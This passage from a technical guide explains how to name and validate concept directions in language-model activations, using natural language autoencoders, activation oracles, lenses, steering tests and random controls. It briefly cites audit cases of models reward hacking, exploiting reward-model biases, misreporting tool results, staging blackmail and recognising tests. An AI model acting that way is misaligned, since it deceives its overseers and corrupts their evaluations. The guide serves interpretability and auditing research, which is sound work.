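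The reconstructor can also turn a description into a direction. Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line, replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, and reconstructed both versions. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time. In principle, someone with only a description could get a candidate direction this way without collecting texts.

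Training an NLA takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, and the NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lets anyone try trained NLAs for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 27 billion, each at one layer. The choice of layer matters because it can change what the descriptions include. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, descriptions from an NLA just before the middle layer mentioned reward models, but those from an NLA two-thirds of the way through did not.

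An *activation oracle* answers questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the prompt contains the layer number, a question, and placeholder tokens to which the experimenters add the activations. The method suits someone who already has a hypothesis, but the question can suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the questions shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10%.

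### How much the readers invent

NLA explanations often contain false claims about the model's input text. For a passage on Korean historical records, the explanation from the Opus 4.6 NLA included a specific source that was not in the passage. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. These checks cover only claims about the text, because nobody can look up what the model represented.

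An explanation can reconstruct an activation well and still contain false claims, although *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that users mostly judge NLAs by their reconstruction score. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitor model used NLA explanations to pick out the true account of an activation. It was right in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives were accounts of other activations, but only 56–64% of the time when the alternative was a fluent account of the same activation with one to four false claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the likely reason, which is that a text can score well on reconstruction by identifying the activation while being wrong about what the activation does. An intervention directly tests whether the text is right about what the activation does.

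It is unclear whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that it grows in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. The paper's variant, Flow-NLA, slows this growth by modelling all the activations a text could describe instead of a single best guess. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that extensions such as reading several layers and positions reduced false claims, but that long training can hurt performance on some auditing tasks.

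Fine-tuned oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026), so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on models trained to keep a secret word. Having the oracle score each word on a list of candidates was the most accurate method in all four cases. To name a direction, one could similarly have the oracle score several plausible names, including close rivals, instead of asking it an open question.

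### Tokens and sentences in an audit

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the J-lens with an NLA as tools for an automated investigator. The investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, assessed 18 claims about what a model was representing in six transcripts. It could request a readout at any token. The readout was either the top 25 J-lens tokens at one layer or an NLA description. A judge model scored the answers and the evidence from 0 to 10.

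The J-lens did about as well as the NLA, or slightly better, in four of the six cases: a staged blackmail test, a planned rhyme, a misreported tool result, and a model that kept writing an answer it had worked out to be wrong. It did worse in the other two. In a case of reward hacking, the J-lens scored 4.5 and the NLA scored 10.0. The J-lens tokens included *reward* and *contestant*, but the investigator found these too vague to conclude that the model was representing a hidden goal or a test. In a case where the model answered an English message in Russian, the J-lens scored 6.0 and the NLA scored 9.9. One claim was that the model had represented the user as Russian before the first obvious clue, the word "vodka", but the J-lens showed no Russian-related tokens before that word.

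The comparison is biased towards the NLA because the correct answers came from an earlier study that had used it. The judge would have counted anything the NLA invented in that study as right. At least the Russian case has independent support. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and they later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. The results suggest starting with the J-lens, which takes almost no compute, and using an NLA when the name has to state a relation, as in "appearing to meet a goal without meeting it".

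### Agreement and new contexts

A direction's name is a hypothesis, and it can't be tested on the same texts that suggested it. Before testing it further, it helps to write the name as a sentence and list some texts that should score high and some near misses that should not.

The easiest test is to build the direction twice from separate material and compute the cosine between the two versions. If the cosine stays low even with as many texts as κ requires, the model may have no single direction for the contrast. A high cosine shows only that the procedure is repeatable. For example, the vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues agreed almost perfectly when built from two halves of the stories, but much less when built from different generators' stories.

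The next test is to measure the direction on texts that weren't used to build it. If it separates the original texts perfectly but new ones hardly at all, it probably tracks the style or topic of the original texts. Some concepts have no labelled texts to test on. For example, nobody can observe whether the model represents its situation as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed the situation in ways that should strengthen or weaken the concept, such as rewriting test questions to look like requests from real users. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues repeated this with their J-lens word score. The score fell on all 11 sets of questions, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

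A direction can pass this test for the wrong reason if the rewrite changes more than the concept. One rewrite turned a formal chemistry question into a message beginning "Hey", so a direction for formality would also have passed. To avoid this when testing a direction for reward hacking, one could give the model the same coding task with and without a test it can cheat on, keeping the wording otherwise identical.

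### Finding examples in natural text

Directions built from synthetic stories may respond only to synthetic stories. To check this, Scherbakov and colleagues searched 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 passages of web text. For each direction and each of its two poles, they took the 128 texts with the strongest readings in each collection. They marked the tokens responsible, and a judge model decided whether the marked words clearly expressed the concept. The table shows how many of the 1,036 concept pairs had at least a given number of confirmed examples in whichever collection gave more:

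| Confirmed examples | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1,036 | 1,036 | 1,036 |
| At least 16 | 1,025 | 1,026 | 1,030 |
| At least 64 | 920 | 934 | 953 |

Every pair had at least one confirmed example in every model, but that is weak evidence. If a concept appears in 1% of texts, 128 random texts contain at least one example 72% of the time. The counts of 16 and 64 are much stronger evidence for rare concepts. For a contrast like formal and casual language, which had some of the most examples, even 64 may be weak evidence, since most texts are one or the other. Giving the judge the same number of random texts, and some of the selected texts with the wrong concept's name, would provide a useful comparison.

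A direction fails this test if the texts with the strongest readings don't fit its name, or fit a broader name better. Passing doesn't show how many examples the direction missed, because the judge sees only those texts. Coverage was thinnest for specialised code and adversarial safety behaviours, so a search for reward hacking should include transcripts of coding agents as well as general web text.

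### Steering, with something to compare it to

Reading tests can't show whether the model uses the direction. For 1,035 of their pairs, Scherbakov and colleagues wrote 24 prompts on the concept's theme that favoured neither pole, then added the direction to the model's activations at up to half their typical length. A judge model rated the answers for the concept, relevance and fluency. At the best layer and strength, the combined score averaged 1.18 to 1.27 out of 2, depending on the model.

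That is much higher than the 0.239 for difference-in-means in AxBench, but the prompts probably explain part of the gap, since each was already related to the concept being tested. One prompt was about whether people can change their economic circumstances. Even without steering, the model wrote that they can through hard work and determination, and steering towards "hardiness" produced nearly the same answer. Steering towards "helplessness" changed the answer completely. The unsteered answers need scores too, to separate the effect of steering from what the model would have written anyway.

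Any large enough vector changes the output, so the test also needs random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens. A direction that is no better than random has a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 random vectors and a 1 in 100 chance of beating 99. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a random control when they edited an NLA description to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. The vector from the edited description made the model give odd numbers, as the user had asked, more often than a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. However, the setting was fragile, and they could not reproduce the original behaviour through the public version of the model.

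The perturbation study used differences between the activations of unrelated texts as its baseline, which is stricter than using uniformly random vectors. It also helps to report the share of prompts on which the output changed as intended, because steering can work on average but have the opposite effect on some prompts, as in work that Braun cites. A direction that passes these tests may still work through a related concept or be one of many vectors with the same effect.

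### Shuffled labels and random dictionaries

One way to check a direction built from labelled texts is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including any choice of layer or position. The resulting direction should classify new texts at chance and steer the model no better than a random vector. If it does well, there is a leak, such as near-copies of the same text in the training and test sets.

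Another quick check is to compare the length of the difference in means with its length after shuffling the pole labels. With κ = 10, the real difference should be about 3.2 times as long as the shuffled one for 100 texts per pole, and about 1.4 times as long for 10. If the lengths are about equal, there is no detectable difference between the poles' mean activations.

Shuffling the labels doesn't rule out confounds, because it breaks the labels' link to the confounds as well as to the concept. If the texts about reward hacking are longer, a direction that tracks only length will also outperform directions found with shuffled labels. To test for this, one can relabel the same texts by length, find a new direction, and compare it with the original.

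Dictionary entries need a different control, since their training uses no labels. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained dictionaries with versions in which some of the weights stayed at or near their random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and also came close on probing and on editing the model's behaviour. In one version, the decoder vectors (the candidate feature directions) stayed fixed at their random starting values, though training could still adjust when each entry activated. A clear theme in the texts that activate an entry most strongly is therefore weak evidence that its decoder vector is a direction the model uses.

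### Eight hundred directions for one behaviour

Even if a direction passes every test, many other directions may work equally well. In July 2024, Jacob G-W described an extreme case in *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*. The experiment used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, and began with a MELBO vector at layer 8 that made the model answer in code.

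Jacob G-W then trained a second vector to produce the same activations at layer 16, averaged over the tokens of one prompt. After each training step, the method removed any component along the first vector, so the two stayed perpendicular. Each new vector had to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code, usually in Python, and they worked on other prompts too. Many later ones made the model refuse instead.

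The new vectors had lengths of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. When Jacob G-W shortened some of them to 7, they stopped working. One explanation is that the optimiser had found unnatural vectors that exploit quirks of the network. Another is that the model stores a common concept like code many times over, though Jacob G-W doubts it would need 800 copies. A reader suggested that each vector might promote a different token common in code, and that the model then writes code to fit that token.

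A simpler explanation is geometric, since hundreds of perpendicular steering vectors can exist even if the model has only one direction for the concept. Suppose that later layers respond only to the projection onto one direction r. In 4,096 dimensions, one can choose 4,096 mutually perpendicular vectors that each have a cosine of 1/64 with r. If each is 64 times as long as a given vector along r, it has the same projection onto r as that vector and therefore the same effect.

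The average of the first 20 code vectors did not produce code, but it may have been too short, since averaging 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 gives a vector of length only about 4.5. Rescaled averages did produce code, as expected if the vectors share a small common component.

However, this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The squared cosines of perpendicular vectors with r can't add up to more than 1, so 800 vectors with equal cosines have at most 1/√800 ≈ 0.035 each. At length 20, that is a projection of 0.7. If that were enough to make the model write code, the original vector of length 7 would need a cosine of only 0.10 with r, and a vector along r would need a length of only 0.7. MELBO searches for vectors with a large effect for their length, so it would probably have found something closer to r. Nonlinear effects of the long vectors are likely to be part of the explanation.

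### Can behaviour identify a direction?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a formal version of the problem. A steering vector is *identifiable* if no other vector, apart from a rescaled copy, has the same effect on the output. For a small vector v, the output changes by about Jv, where J is the Jacobian from the layer to the output scores. If some vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

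J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv.

Adding any multiple of v₀ to a steering vector leaves its effect unchanged. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two coordinates, (1, 0) and (1, 5) steer identically, although their cosine similarity is only about 0.2.

The algebra is right, but J differs from prompt to prompt, so the proof requires a v₀ that has no effect on any prompt. The paper does not show that one exists. It uses low variance in activations to estimate how many directions have no effect. But activations from 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 directions, so more than 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would look unused even if the model used them all. Directions with little variance can also matter a great deal, as Quemy's compression experiments suggest.

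The experiments are also less conclusive than they look. For five traits, such as formality, adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector hardly changed the ratings of the output, but a vector of that length is a small addition if the steering vector is much longer. When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, the output scores changed considerably. For truthfulness in Qwen2.5-3B, they changed by 118, slightly more than the 113 from steering itself.

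Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores even more than adding a perpendicular vector did. In Qwen, the shift from adding was 0.67 to 0.73 times the shift from replacing. This is about what the geometry implies. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moves the activation by one length, and replacing the vector moves it by √2 lengths, so the expected ratio is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

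Their broader conclusion still holds, because the 800 code vectors show that very different vectors can produce the same behaviour. So "the direction" for a concept is ambiguous unless one also says what it is supposed to do. Later layers may respond to many vectors, but a narrower definition is the vector that the model itself produces when the concept is present. A difference in means on well-matched texts estimates this vector, although the estimate depends on which texts are contrasted. To test whether any of the 800 vectors is a feature direction in this sense, one could let the model write code without steering and measure which projections onto them rise, much as *Power Steering* did for arithmetic.

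A precise report would therefore describe the direction as "the difference in means between faked and admitted failures at layer 20" and include the test results, rather than calling it "the deception direction".

### When a test goes wrong

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent extractions have a low cosine | Too few or too varied texts, or no single direction | Add matched pairs; if the cosine stays low, look for a subspace |
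| The halves of one dataset agree, but different writers' texts do not | The direction includes the writer's style | Add another writer and average the directions |
| Classification is near perfect on the original texts and poor on new ones | The direction tracks length, topic or wording | Match these features and rebuild the direction |
| The strongest texts suggest one name and the lens another | The texts share an incidental theme | Write new texts that separate the two names, then steer |
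| The lens shows only unrelated tokens | The concept has no token, or the layer is too early | Read the strongest texts; try a free-text reader on their activations |
| A free-text reader makes a claim that nothing else supports | The reader may have invented it | Check neighbouring tokens, then test the claim by steering |
| The direction reads well but does not steer | It is a reading vector, or the layer or strength is wrong | Try the plain difference in means at several layers and strengths |
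| Random vectors of the same length steer as well | The effect is a general disturbance | Reduce the strength; if nothing specific remains, reject the direction |
| The direction steers but never appears in normal activations | The optimiser found an unnatural vector | Collect texts that show the behaviour and build a difference in means |
| Perpendicular vectors have the same effect | They share a small component, or reach the same state in different ways | Compare the shortest effective lengths and the projections in unsteered runs |
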